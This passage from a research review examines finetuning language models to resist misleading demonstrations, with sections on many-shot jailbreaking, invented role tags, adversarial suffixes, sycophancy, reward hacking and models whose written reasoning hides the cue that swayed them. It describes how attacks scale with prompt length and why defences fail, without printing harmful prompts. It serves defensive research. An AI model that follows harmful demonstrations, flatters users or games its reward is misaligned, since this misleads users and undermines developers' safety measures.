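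The sums are a weaker test than the scores suggest, because all of them are false and a model that always contradicts the user would get every one right. The professor in the training data was right about half the time, so training did not reward that habit, but the test could not have detected it. The researchers tried true sums in preliminary work and dropped them because the models could not reliably recognise them as true, even without a user opinion. The largest improvements also came on the two tests whose wording most resembled the training prompts. Smaller improvements on the philosophy and politics questions, which are worded differently, suggest that the models learned more than a response to one template.

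### Fixed targets and the model's own answers

In this design, the targets come from the labels in public data sets. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that fixed targets become outdated in two ways. A developer may change the rules for how a model should respond, so old answers teach the old rules. The answers may also come from a weaker model, and training on them can lower the quality of a stronger one.

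They tested the second concern by training Gemma and Gemini models against sycophancy. Training on targets written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than training on fresh answers from the model being trained, except on sycophancy in the smallest model, where the two tied. This comparison is weak evidence about fixed targets that are short and correct, because a label like "positive" is the same whoever writes it, while a written-out solution or a refusal also carries its author's style and mistakes.

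Self-generated targets have a different weakness, which is that a model's wrong answers can become targets. Wei and colleagues' filter removes the questions that the model gets wrong, but consistency training can keep them. If it keeps a sarcastic review that the model mistook for praise, it teaches the model to answer "positive" even after demonstrations that would have helped it notice the sarcasm. A developer can avoid this by keeping only the answers that match a trusted label.

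Training a model on its own answers can also preserve its bad habits. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 open models that they had finetuned to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, but made sycophancy worse.

Some of these methods sample several answers and choose one as the target, such as the one the model is most confident in. Africa and Mani proved that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, choosing the highest-scoring one makes misalignment at least as likely as taking a single random sample, and drawing more samples does not reduce the risk. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned, the same choice helps. In their experiments, much of the improvement came from finetuning on the model's own answers,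 even without selection, while selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

### Three rules that fit the same data

A low loss shows that a model gives the right answers to its training prompts, but not which rule it follows. Suppose that every training prompt contains four film reviews with flipped labels, always in the same layout, and that the target is always the true label. At least three rules fit these prompts perfectly:

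- Ignore all demonstrations.
- Ignore demonstrations that contradict what the model knows.
- Ignore demonstrations in this template.

The rules lead to different predictions for other prompts. In the table, "invented labels" are words such as "foo" and "bar" that replace "negative" and "positive".

| Prompt | Ignore all | Ignore contradictions | Ignore this template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, training template | true label | true label | true label |
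| Flipped labels, new template | true label | true label | flipped label |
| Invented labels, training template | guess | demonstrated label | guess |
| Invented labels, new template | guess | demonstrated label | demonstrated label |

A developer can add the last three kinds of prompt to the training data, with the true or demonstrated label as the target. Flipped labels in varied templates then raise the loss of a model that has only learned to distrust one template, and invented labels raise the loss of a model that ignores all in-context examples. Only the second of the three rules therefore fits the whole mixture.

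The number of demonstrations has to vary too. A model trained only on prompts with four flipped reviews may still follow the labels when a prompt has 40. The number should also be independent of whether the demonstrations are reliable. If prompts with four demonstrations are always misleading and prompts with 16 never are, the model can learn to go by the number instead of reading the labels. Templates should also vary independently of reliability.

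A model trained on invented labels could learn to follow demonstrations only when the labels are nonsense words. Training can prevent this by including correct demonstrations with ordinary labels, but only for tasks where the model needs the demonstrations to answer correctly. For example, a company may sort customer messages into "urgent" and "routine" by its own criteria, which the model cannot know without examples. Correct demonstrations for easy film reviews would not help, because the model can classify the reviews correctly while ignoring the demonstrations.

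The easy reviews also help exclude another rule, reversing whatever the demonstrations suggest. If there are only two labels and every demonstration is flipped, this rule always gives the true answer. Adding correct demonstrations to the training data creates examples where it gives the wrong one. Wei and colleagues excluded a similar rule by making the professor's opinion random.

#### Evidence that the choice of examples matters

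Finetuning on demonstrations can unintentionally weaken a model's attention to their labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones lowered performance only slightly. The paper suggests that finetuning on prompts with demonstrations encourages models to essentially ignore which label goes with which input. One possible explanation is that when a model can answer without the demonstrations, using them does little to reduce the training loss.

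The similarity between the demonstrations and the question also matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes finetuning four open models with correct demonstrations for translation, database queries and the conversion of sentences into formal commands. Models trained with randomly chosen demonstrations gained little from closely related examples at test time. When the training demonstrations resembled the question, the models became more likely to copy labels from the prompt and did worse on questions with no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations, both within prompts and across batches of training data, avoided both problems. A defence that draws its misleading examples at random could therefore teach a model to ignore useful ones, even if every target is correct.

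The target answer in the training examples determines whether a model learns to resist a pattern in its prompt or to follow it. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) includes a test in which a model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Demonstrations without finetuning worked badly, but finetuning on prompts that contained demonstrations made the model much better at giving the swapped answers. Training a model to resist the swap would use the same kind of prompt with the true answer as the target.

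Training on invented labels can also make a model more likely to follow examples that contradict what it knows. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, models trained on invented labels followed flipped labels more often than chance on some data sets, while instruction-tuned models did so on none. A developer who adds invented labels to preserve the model's use of context may therefore weaken its resistance to contradictory examples, so the proportions of the mixture need testing.

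Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, also used mixed data to teach a model when to use context. They combined passages that contradict the model's knowledge with irrelevant passages, to teach it to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicted what the model knew, and to ignore an irrelevant one. This is nearly the opposite of a defence against false demonstrations, which teaches a model to ignore examples that contradict what it knows.

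Simple finetuning may not teach such a condition. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) examined questions that require a model to accept a changed fact and combine it with others it knows. Finetuning tended to produce shortcuts or damage existing knowledge, and the models either ignored the context or relied on it too much. The controlled tests used one changed fact and two reasoning steps, so the difficulty does not depend on long or complicated prompts.

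A model that learned the second rule perfectly would still fail on the CAMEO prompt, where the demonstrations that contradict ordinary usage are right. To handle that case, the training data would also need prompts that state a special labelling scheme, with targets that follow it.

### Trials with wrong demonstrations and true targets

Few experiments have tried this combination directly. Researchers who built password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password, remarked that it is easy to train a model to ignore few-shot prompts. But they ran no few-shot experiments, and their only related evidence came from single-demonstration prompts, which they used in both training and testing.

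Kung and Peng (2023) ran a closer trial in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, though they were studying instruction tuning, not looking for a defence. They finetuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on hundreds of tasks and tested it on others. Every prompt described the task. One version added a correct worked example, another added an example with a wrong answer in the right format, and the third had no example. The target answers were correct in all three.

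When the test prompts contained correct examples, the model trained on wrong examples did almost as well as the one trained on correct examples for up to 50 training items per task, and fell slightly behind at 200. All three models scored lower when the test prompts contained wrong examples, including the one trained on wrong examples.

This counts against the idea that true targets automatically make a model immune to false demonstrations. But it is not strong evidence about override, because Kung and Peng did not select questions that the model could already answer, so a lower score may reflect the loss of a useful hint. The largest drops came on tasks such as word analogies, where a model must complete "soda is to can as water is to" with a word like "bottle" and a good example shows what kind of relation to look for. Much of the training's benefit may also have come from learning the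 format of the answers. On classification tasks, a model trained on very little data scored 43%, while random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6%.

#### Small models and number problems

Experiments on simpler problems have given better results. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used small networks with the same design as GPT-2 but trained only on numbers. Each prompt contained 40 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of 20 numbers and y = w · x for a hidden list of weights w. The network had to predict y for a new x. An attacker altered a few pairs to push the prediction toward a chosen wrong value.

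After 500,000 steps of normal training, the researchers finetuned the network for 100,000 steps on attacked prompts, computing each new attack against the current network. This greatly reduced the effect of attacks of the same type, and worked about as well as including attacks from the beginning. Training on attacks that altered three pairs also gave substantial protection against attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacks altered x. Training against altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts.

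The network cannot learn to ignore all demonstrations, because every prompt has a new w that can only be worked out from the pairs the attacker left alone. The result shows that finetuning can make a network discount bad examples and still use good ones. But even with seven altered pairs, 33 of the 40 remain correct, and they all fit a single formula. When every film review in a prompt has a flipped label, there is no correct majority to rely on, so the model has to detect the errors using what it has already learned.

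A similar limit applies to *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), which uses another artificial task. The researchers flipped 40% of the prompt labels at random but left the target labels clean, and the network still reached perfect accuracy on new questions. Most of the prompt labels were still right, so following the majority was enough. In image classification, *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reports that mislabelling about 10% of the demonstrations during training helped a model generalise to other kinds of images. Occasional errors like these can make a network rely less on any one example, but they do not test whether it can resist a consistent false pattern.

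#### Rewards in place of target answers

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea on multiple-choice questions in *Pigeonholing*. They put wrong answers into the training prompts, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier replies to the same question. They did not use supervised finetuning; in the main version, the model wrote its own answer and received a reward if it was correct. This reward serves the same purpose as a target answer that doesn't depend on the demonstrations.

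The table compares this training with the same reward-based training on clean prompts. Each score is the percentage of correct answers after three wrong assistant replies, on data sets not used in training.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: clean / with errors | GPQA: clean / with errors | SocialIQA: clean / with errors | MotiveBench: clean / with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.6 / 16.9 | 19.2 / 22.2 | 55.8 / 62.2 | 34.6 / 56.7 |
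| Gemma 2 2B | 11.4 / 17.0 | 4.0 / 33.8 | 45.5 / 61.8 | 0.0 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.4 / 62.7 | 16.2 / 17.7 | 54.4 / 62.5 | 42.5 / 62.1 |

The gains on the two social reasoning tests, SocialIQA and MotiveBench, are large for all three models. On the academic questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the gains are small or absent for both Qwen models. Both still score below 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing among its four options, which suggests that the wrong replies still influence them.

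Nam and colleagues report average improvements of 43% for wrong replies from the assistant and 60% for wrong suggestions from the user. The second figure is high partly because the comparison model, which was trained on clean prompts, did poorly. On ARC, the set of science questions used for training, Qwen2.5 3B scored 71.6% with a wrong suggestion before any training, 14.4% after training on clean prompts, and 91.5% after training with errors. Training with errors therefore gained 77 points over training on clean prompts, but only 20 over the untrained model. The improvements did not necessarily carry over to conversations in which a model had to correct its own earlier attempts.

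Because the inserted answers were wrong, the models may have learned to avoid any answer already in the conversation. Gemma's 33.8% on GPQA is close to the 33.3% that a model would get by rejecting the inserted answer and guessing among the other three. The match could be a coincidence. Inserting correct answers would test the explanation directly, because a model that had learned to avoid earlier answers would then do worse than it does with no earlier answer.

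## Experiments that vary the number of harmful demonstrations

In many-shot jailbreaking, harmful demonstrations in the prompt override a model's trained refusal. An attacker can add as many as fit in the context window, the maximum length of the model's input, so finetuning that works against 10 demonstrations is of limited use if it fails against 100. Tests with few demonstrations can therefore be misleading. When Anthropic tested Claude 2.0 on requests for help with deception, the model gave harmful answers about 1% of the time after 8 demonstrations, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205.

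### The power law

Success rates reveal little when the attack almost never works. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of a particular harmful answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. Averaged over many requests, this quantity L depended on the number of demonstrations n roughly as follows:

L(n) = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve and, when K is zero, equals L after one demonstration. The exponent α sets how quickly further demonstrations weaken the refusal, since each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). K is the level that L approaches as n grows without limit. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −α, and changing C moves it up or down.

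Suppose that an attack works once L has fallen to a threshold T. With K at zero, the attacker needs

n = (C / T)^(1/α)

demonstrations. The table starts from C / T = 10 and α = 0.5.

| Effect of finetuning | C / T | α | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 10² = 100 |
| Doubles C | 20 | 0.5 | 20² = 400 |
| Halves α | 10 | 0.25 | 10⁴ = 10,000 |

Doubling C makes the attack four times as long, while halving α makes it 100 times as long. Raising C can still help when α is small. At α = 0.1, doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and the longer prompt may not fit in the context window. But a long enough prompt will always succeed if α is above zero and K is below the threshold. To prevent this, finetuning has to reduce α to zero or raise K above the threshold.

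### Finetuning that raised the curve without flattening it

Anthropic first measured how the curve changed during ordinary training on conversations, using supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. Both methods raised C, so harmful answers became less likely at a given number of demonstrations, but neither reduced α.

The company then trained a model on examples of the attack. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 demonstrations. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, but the target answer was always harmless. The tests used up to 30 demonstrations. As training continued, to about 1.07 billion tokens (word-pieces), C rose but α stayed about the same, so harmful demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely at nearly the original rate.

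After enough training, the curve for harmless answers flattened. Demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made such answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give them. The training therefore changed how the model responded to harmless demonstrations but left its response to harmful ones largely intact, which is close to the opposite of what a defender wants.

Reinforcement learning on the attack gave a similar result. Anthropic used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to 10 demonstrations. The model wrote its own answers and was penalized for harmful ones. C rose and α did not fall, including when the share of attack prompts in the training mix varied. K did not change significantly under supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning.

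Anthropic concluded that none of these methods gave lasting protection. An attacker can combine many-shot jailbreaking with other techniques that lower C again, and larger models in the same family tended to have a larger α. Anthropic did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of finetuning could work. It also tried adding a written warning before and after the prompt, which needs no training. This cut the success rate of a 205-demonstration attack on deception requests from 61% to 2%, though success rates are hard to compare with the finetuning results, which are likelihoods.

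### Finetuning that flattened the curve

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery got a much better result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They combined finetuning with input sanitisation. Chat models use special tags to mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The company hosting the model sanitises input by removing these tags from the user's text, so an attacker who wants to fake a conversation has to invent substitutes.

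The training set had about 4,000 examples. The attack prompts contained 8 to 65 demonstrations in which an assistant insults the user, or 8 to 49 in which it answers harmful questions. Half of these prompts used the real tags and half used invented ones. Every attack ended with a polite answer or a refusal, and the researchers computed the loss only on that ending. The training set also included ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's manner, and number sequences that the model could continue only by learning from the examples in the prompt.

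The experiments used 0 to 48 demonstrations from four collections. Two had also supplied the training attacks, but the tests used new examples from them. The other two were different collections of harmful requests. The table compares the model before and after finetuning. For the longest attacks, the middle columns give the percentage of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. The last column gives the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes, where a negative slope means that more demonstrations make the harmful answer more likely.

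| Attack | Appropriate, real tags: before / after | Appropriate, invented tags: before / after | Slope, invented tags: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | 56 / 98 | 99 / 98 | −0.022 / −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71 / 99 | 100 / 100 | −0.003 / +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79 / 96 | 100 / 100 | −0.007 / +0.001 |
| Insults, training source | 4 / 100 | 27 / 99 | −0.013 / +0.005 |

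With the real tags, finetuning almost eliminated inappropriate answers. With invented tags, the original model already resisted nearly all the attacks that sought harmful information, so there was little to correct except the insults. The slopes became slightly positive in three collections, so extra demonstrations no longer helped the attacker within the tested range.

On harmful requests from the training source, the slope shrank but stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery extended this line and estimated that jailbreaks would start to work again at around 2⁸ (256) demonstrations. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model. However, Meta released Llama 3.1 with a 128,000-token window, so an attack of that length should fit.

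The researchers also checked whether finetuning had harmed the model's other abilities. It did as well as before at turning ones and zeros into "odds" and "evens", with up to 64 examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, also held up. It refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. In long friendly conversations, AI judges preferred the original model's answers when comparing the two models side by side, but rated both models' answers as appropriate equally often when seeing them individually. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce this change in style.

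These checks are encouraging but fairly easy to pass. The task with ones and zeros resembles the number sequences in the training data, and its examples do not contradict anything the model knows. Passing it shows that the model can still learn from some examples, but not that it would still adopt an unusual labelling scheme when a user has good reason to want one.

In another version, the researchers also trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the attack prompts. This flattened the curve very well, and the model's own answers looked good in tests. They still judged the method too dangerous, because the model might be learning the harmful behaviour. The slope alone could not have shown whether the method was safe, since a model that readily gave harmful answers without any demonstrations could also have a flat curve.

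### Why the results differ

The studies differ in too many ways for a firm explanation of their different results, but too little training by Anthropic is unlikely to be the reason. Even if each of Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 examples had filled the 8,192-token window, their training set would have held about 33 million tokens, around a thirtieth of what Anthropic used.

#### Length of the training attacks

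Anthropic trained on at most 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48, so none of their tests had more demonstrations than their longest training prompts. Their flat curves may therefore show that the model learned to resist attacks of lengths it saw in training.

It is reasonable to reply that a developer can train on longer attacks, but length cannot easily account for all of Anthropic's result. The company reports that α was largely unaffected across its test range, which includes the 1 to 10 demonstrations used in training. If training on attacks of a given length were enough to flatten the curve at that length, the curve should have flattened somewhat between 1 and 10 demonstrations.

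Work on another kind of attack suggests that training on short prompts can protect against somewhat longer ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker adds a string of optimised text to the end. In every experiment, training on 20-token strings reduced the success of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

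Fu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of a simplified network that predicts numbers from examples, some of which an attacker has altered. The bound grows with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the numbers of altered examples in testing and training. This ratio is √30 / 10, or about 0.55, for Anthropic's longest test and √48 / 49, or about 0.14, for Ackerman and Panickssery's longest test on harmful requests. By this rough guide, Anthropic's test was considerably harder relative to its training. The comparison is loose because the proof assumes that the prompt also contains unaltered examples, while a many-shot attack may contain only harmful ones.

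#### Size of the model

Larger models learn faster from demonstrations, so a curve that finetuning can flatten in an 8-billion-parameter model might stay steep in a larger one. Anthropic's finding that α tends to grow with model size supports this explanation. But Anthropic also saw no fall in α when it used reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Size could be part of the explanation, and a fair test would train several sizes of one model on the same data.

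#### Format of the attack

Ackerman and Panickssery varied the tags in their training prompts, which may have taught the model to recognise faked conversations in many forms. It made little difference whether the invented tags stayed the same within a training prompt. Anthropic varied the content more, mixing harmless and harmful questions with harmless and harmful answers.

A difference in test format alone is unlikely to explain the gap. When Anthropic swapped, translated or replaced the tags in its attacks, C changed substantially but α did not. That experiment changed only the test prompts, so varying the tags during training might still reduce α.

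#### Measurement and fit

Anthropic summed the negative log-likelihood over an answer's tokens, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it. If all answers have the same length, averaging divides every value by the same number, which changes C and K but not α. If lengths differ, the sum gives more weight to long answers. This could shift the slope somewhat, but probably not enough to reverse its sign.

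More seriously, a straight-line fit cannot distinguish a lower α from a higher K. Suppose C is 10 and α is 0.5. If K is zero, L falls from 5 after 4 demonstrations to 1.25 after 64, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. If finetuning only raises K to 5, L falls from 10 to 6.25, and the slope is only −0.17. Some of the flattening in Llama could therefore reflect a higher K, which would help a defender if K ends up above the level at which attacks succeed.

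The positive slopes fit neither description, because the formula's value can only fall when C and α are positive. Perhaps the finetuned model refuses more firmly as harmful demonstrations accumulate, because it has learned to treat a long series of them as a sign of an attack. Such a model could still be vulnerable to a series that looked different from its training prompts.

Training on longer attacks is the most plausible single reason for the better result, but the evidence does not separate its effect from that of other differences. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on data that differs only in the maximum number of demonstrations per attack, 10 for one copy and 65 for the other, and then testing both on attacks with well over 65.

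### Marking who wrote each token

Role embeddings are a related defence in which the developer adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal representation of every token, with one vector for user text and another for assistant text. Ordinary tags mark only where a turn begins and ends, and an attacker can imitate them. With role embeddings, every token of a scripted conversation inside a user's message would carry the user vector, including the lines written as the assistant's. The model still needs finetuning to learn what the vectors mean.

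Preliminary trials on Llama 3, with about 2,000 training examples, were promising. Finetuning with role embeddings flattened the curve for harmful answers more than finetuning on the same data without them. However, it also flattened the curve on harmless number sequences, which suggests the model had become worse at learning from examples in general.

Ackerman and Panickssery later tried vectors taken from the model's own representations, random vectors and vectors learned through training, adding them at different layers and strengths. None reliably beat finetuning alone, which did at least as well even before the researchers improved their training data. Without finetuning, the vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disrupted normal use of the prompt.

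They also gave the model preliminary exercises in which it had to use the marks, for example by repeating only the tokens marked as the assistant's. The model learned this perfectly, but the skill did not transfer to refusing many-shot attacks. So far, there is little reason to prefer role embeddings to finetuning alone. However, in all these trials they added the vectors to a finished model, and using them from the start of chat training might give a different result.

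### A Bayesian account of the curve

The power law describes the shape of the curve without explaining it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives an alternative law from Bayes' theorem. It treats a model as if it were estimating which of several behaviours the prompt calls for. In this account, the model starts with a prior probability for each behaviour, and each demonstration shifts probability toward the behaviours that make that demonstration likely.

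With two behaviours, harmful and safe, their law implies that after n demonstrations

odds of harmful behaviour = (ρ_h / ρ_s) × (P_h / P_s)^(en)

Here ρ_h and ρ_s are the prior probabilities of the two behaviours, P_h and P_s are the probabilities of a harmful demonstration under each, and e measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Finetuning could lower ρ_h, which would make the model start out safer. It could also change e or the two P values, which would alter how much each demonstration counts or how likely a harmful answer eventually becomes.

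A safer starting point helps less under this law than under the power law, because lowering the prior only adds to the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, while raising C multiplies it. Suppose the prior odds of harmful behaviour are one to a million and each demonstration doubles them. After 20 demonstrations, the odds are about even. If finetuning makes the prior odds 1,000 times smaller, the attacker needs only 10 more demonstrations to reach the same point, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

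Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour on a many-shot jailbreaking test and three personality tests, but with enough demonstrations, the estimated probability of that behaviour still approached its maximum in both versions. This agrees with Anthropic's result for ordinary finetuning. The researchers had not trained the instruction-tuned model on the attacks themselves, so the result is not evidence against that kind of training.

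The researchers trained small networks on sequences from five artificial sources, then finetuned them on only one source to suppress the other four. A little finetuning mainly changed the networks' priors. Enough finetuning also lowered the probabilities they assigned to typical sequences from the suppressed sources. The priors of larger networks changed more slowly, so these networks needed more finetuning.

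Direct preference optimization changed the networks' knowledge of the sources more than supervised finetuning did, and it damaged their knowledge of the source that the researchers wanted to keep. After this training, none of the proposed formulas fitted the curves as well. The results show that finetuning can change more than the prior. However, these networks learned from artificial sequences, so the amounts of finetuning used are a poor guide to what a large language model would need.

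Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave models able to learn harmful behaviour from demonstrations because it uses so much less computation than the original training. Anthropic's long run of targeted finetuning is a reason to doubt that more finetuning alone would solve the problem. Ackerman and Panickssery's much smaller run is a reason to think that the choice of training prompts matters at least as much as the amount of finetuning.

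### Newer tests on Llama and on reasoning models

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly study a defence that adds one example of a refusal to the prompt. They compare the success rate of attacks under this defence and under two existing methods of finetuning on safety data, using Llama 3.1 8B and another open model.

Researchers cannot tell whether finetuning raised or flattened the curve of success rate against number of demonstrations if they measure at only one number. They would have to measure at several, with and without each kind of training.

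For models that reason before answering, attack success also depends on how much they reason. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success of a fixed-length attack eventually fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. On some tasks success rose at first, because the attack did not work when the model did very little reasoning. A curve of attack success against the number of demonstrations therefore holds only for a given amount of reasoning, and a defender can respond to longer attacks by letting the model reason more.

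### What a curve can prove about longer prompts

A model that resists attacks at the lengths tested may still be vulnerable at greater lengths, which limits both main studies. Ackerman and Panickssery found flat slopes but tested only up to 48 demonstrations, so any claim of safety beyond that would be an extrapolation. Anthropic tested attacks on its existing models with hundreds of demonstrations, but it tested targeted supervised finetuning only up to 30, so its conclusion that this training would fail against very long prompts is also an extrapolation.

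Extrapolation depends on the formula, even when several formulas fit the measurements about equally well. Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law, the power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. The bounded power law replaces n with 1 + n / n_c, where n_c is a fitted constant, so that the curve has a finite value when there are no demonstrations. The logistic curve is S-shaped when the number of demonstrations is on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the four formulas' average errors in fitting complete curves from seven real models and in predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5% in small artificial networks.

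| Formula | Error in fitting real models | Error in predicting the rest of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.114 |

The errors in the first column are nearly the same, and most of the differences are not statistically significant. In the second column, the largest error is more than twice the smallest. The Bayesian law predicted best, but those networks had no safety finetuning, which can change the shape of the curve.

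Theory does not settle what happens with very long prompts either. Anthropic analysed a simplified network that averages the information from all the demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations, n, grows, the average converges and the probability of a harmful answer approaches a limit. The difference between the probability and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The limit can be below 1. If finetuning lowered it to 0.0001, for example, further demonstrations could not push the probability much above that level, and K would be about 9.2. Experiments are needed to find out whether finetuning can do this in a real model.

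Averages can also hide weak points. If L is 0.1 for half of the requests and 9.9 for the other half, the average is 5, which looks safe even though the model is very likely to give the harmful answer to half of them. In a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) likewise describes a power law for a set of prompts as a whole, which breaks down once the hardest prompt dominates the result.

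A developer can avoid extrapolation by testing up to the longest prompt that the product accepts. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate 32,000 tokens for 256 demonstrations, or 125 tokens each, so a window of one million tokens would hold about 8,000 demonstrations. A flat curve up to that number would be strong evidence that the model resists this attack in this format. Testing only up to 48 demonstrations covers less than 1% of the window.

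## Experiments that test formats left out of training

A developer cannot train on every misleading prompt a model will receive, so this training is much more useful if it also works on formats left out of the training data. To test this, researchers train a model on one kind of misleading prompt and try it on others. They compare it with the original model and, in the better experiments, with a control model finetuned on the same questions without the misleading part. The control matters because any further finetuning can change how a model responds to a misleading prompt.

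### How far a test is from the training data

A new format can differ slightly or greatly from the old one. The table lists possible tests for a model trained only on four flipped film reviews in a single template, ordered from the nearest format to the farthest.

| What changes | Example of a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Only the questions | Other film reviews with flipped labels, in the same template |
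| The wording | Flipped reviews in a new layout, with "good" and "bad" as labels |
| The task | News reports with their topics swapped |
| The number of examples | 40 flipped reviews, or one flipped review among 20 correct ones |
| The kind of cue | No flipped examples, but a user who suggests the wrong answer |

A model that has only learned to ignore examples in one template can pass the nearest test and fail all the others. The order of the middle rows is a judgement. Adding more examples seems a harder test than changing the task, because extra examples can strengthen the pull toward the wrong answer, as they do in many-shot jailbreaking. A new kind of cue is farthest from training because it may share nothing with the training prompts except that it points to a wrong answer. Many experiments make several of these changes at once.

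### One trained bias and eight held-out ones

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) describes the most informative test of new cues, which is also one of the oldest. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one misleading cue, which they call a bias, and tested it on eight others. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering but rarely mentioned the cue that had influenced it.

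For their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the researchers added a user's suggestion to each question, such as "If you ask me, my answer would be E", and finetuned the model to give the reasoning and answer it had given without the suggestion. They picked the suggested option at random, so the model could not succeed by rejecting every suggestion. The data consisted of 10,000 question prompts, half with written reasoning and half without, and 10,000 ordinary instructions. The control model was finetuned on a similar mixture without the suggestions.

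The main measure is the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong option when a cue points to it. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 picked that option 12.5% of the time. With one wrongly labelled example in the prompt, it did so 48% of the time, so its biased reasoning rate was 35.5 percentage points. For tests that ask "Are you sure?" or change the order of two texts, the rate is the share of answers that changed. Most tests used 600 questions from four data sets that were not in the training data.

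| Bias | Misleading part of the prompt | Original | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Post hoc | The assistant seems to have already answered wrongly | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong few-shot | One example has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument | A faulty argument supports a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
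| Squares | A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | In the examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact draws attention to one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Position | The order of two texts that the model has to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

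BCT removed 86% of the effect of the cue used in training and 37% of the average effect of the other cues. The control removed 12% of that average effect, so most of the improvement on the other cues came from training on the misleading prompts.

Varied wording in the training data helped a lot. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, added negative versions ("I don't think the answer is B") and varied its position in the prompt. When they used a single version, training removed only 20% of the average effect on held-out biases.

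The two weakest results have plausible explanations. A faulty argument gives the model reasoning steps to copy, while a suggestion gives it only an answer. Changing the order of two texts adds no words that the model could learn to ignore. Training also failed to make the model more consistent when GPT-4 rephrased the questions. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to discount certain kinds of added text, rather than to answer consistently in general.

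#### The three biases built from few-shot prompts

Wrong few-shot, Squares and Hindsight are closest to this report's subject because their misleading material is in the demonstrations. The results get worse the less the cue looks like a suggested answer.

In the wrong few-shot test, one demonstration is the test question itself with a wrong label, alongside one to five correctly labelled questions. The prompt also tells the model to ignore incorrect labels. BCT reduced the effect of the wrong label by a little under two thirds compared with the control. This large improvement is not surprising, because the model can go wrong by copying the label, much as it might copy a user's suggestion. Accuracy on these prompts rose from 35.3% to 47.9%, still well below the 59.4% that the trained model scored without the wrong example.

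Squares requires the model to pick up a pattern. Every label in the demonstrations is correct, and a black square appears beside each correct option. In the final question, the square appears beside a wrong option. BCT lowered the rate from 52 to 21, but the control, which was finetuned on ordinary questions, lowered it to 34, so more than half of the improvement came from that ordinary finetuning. The rate with BCT was 38% lower than with the control.

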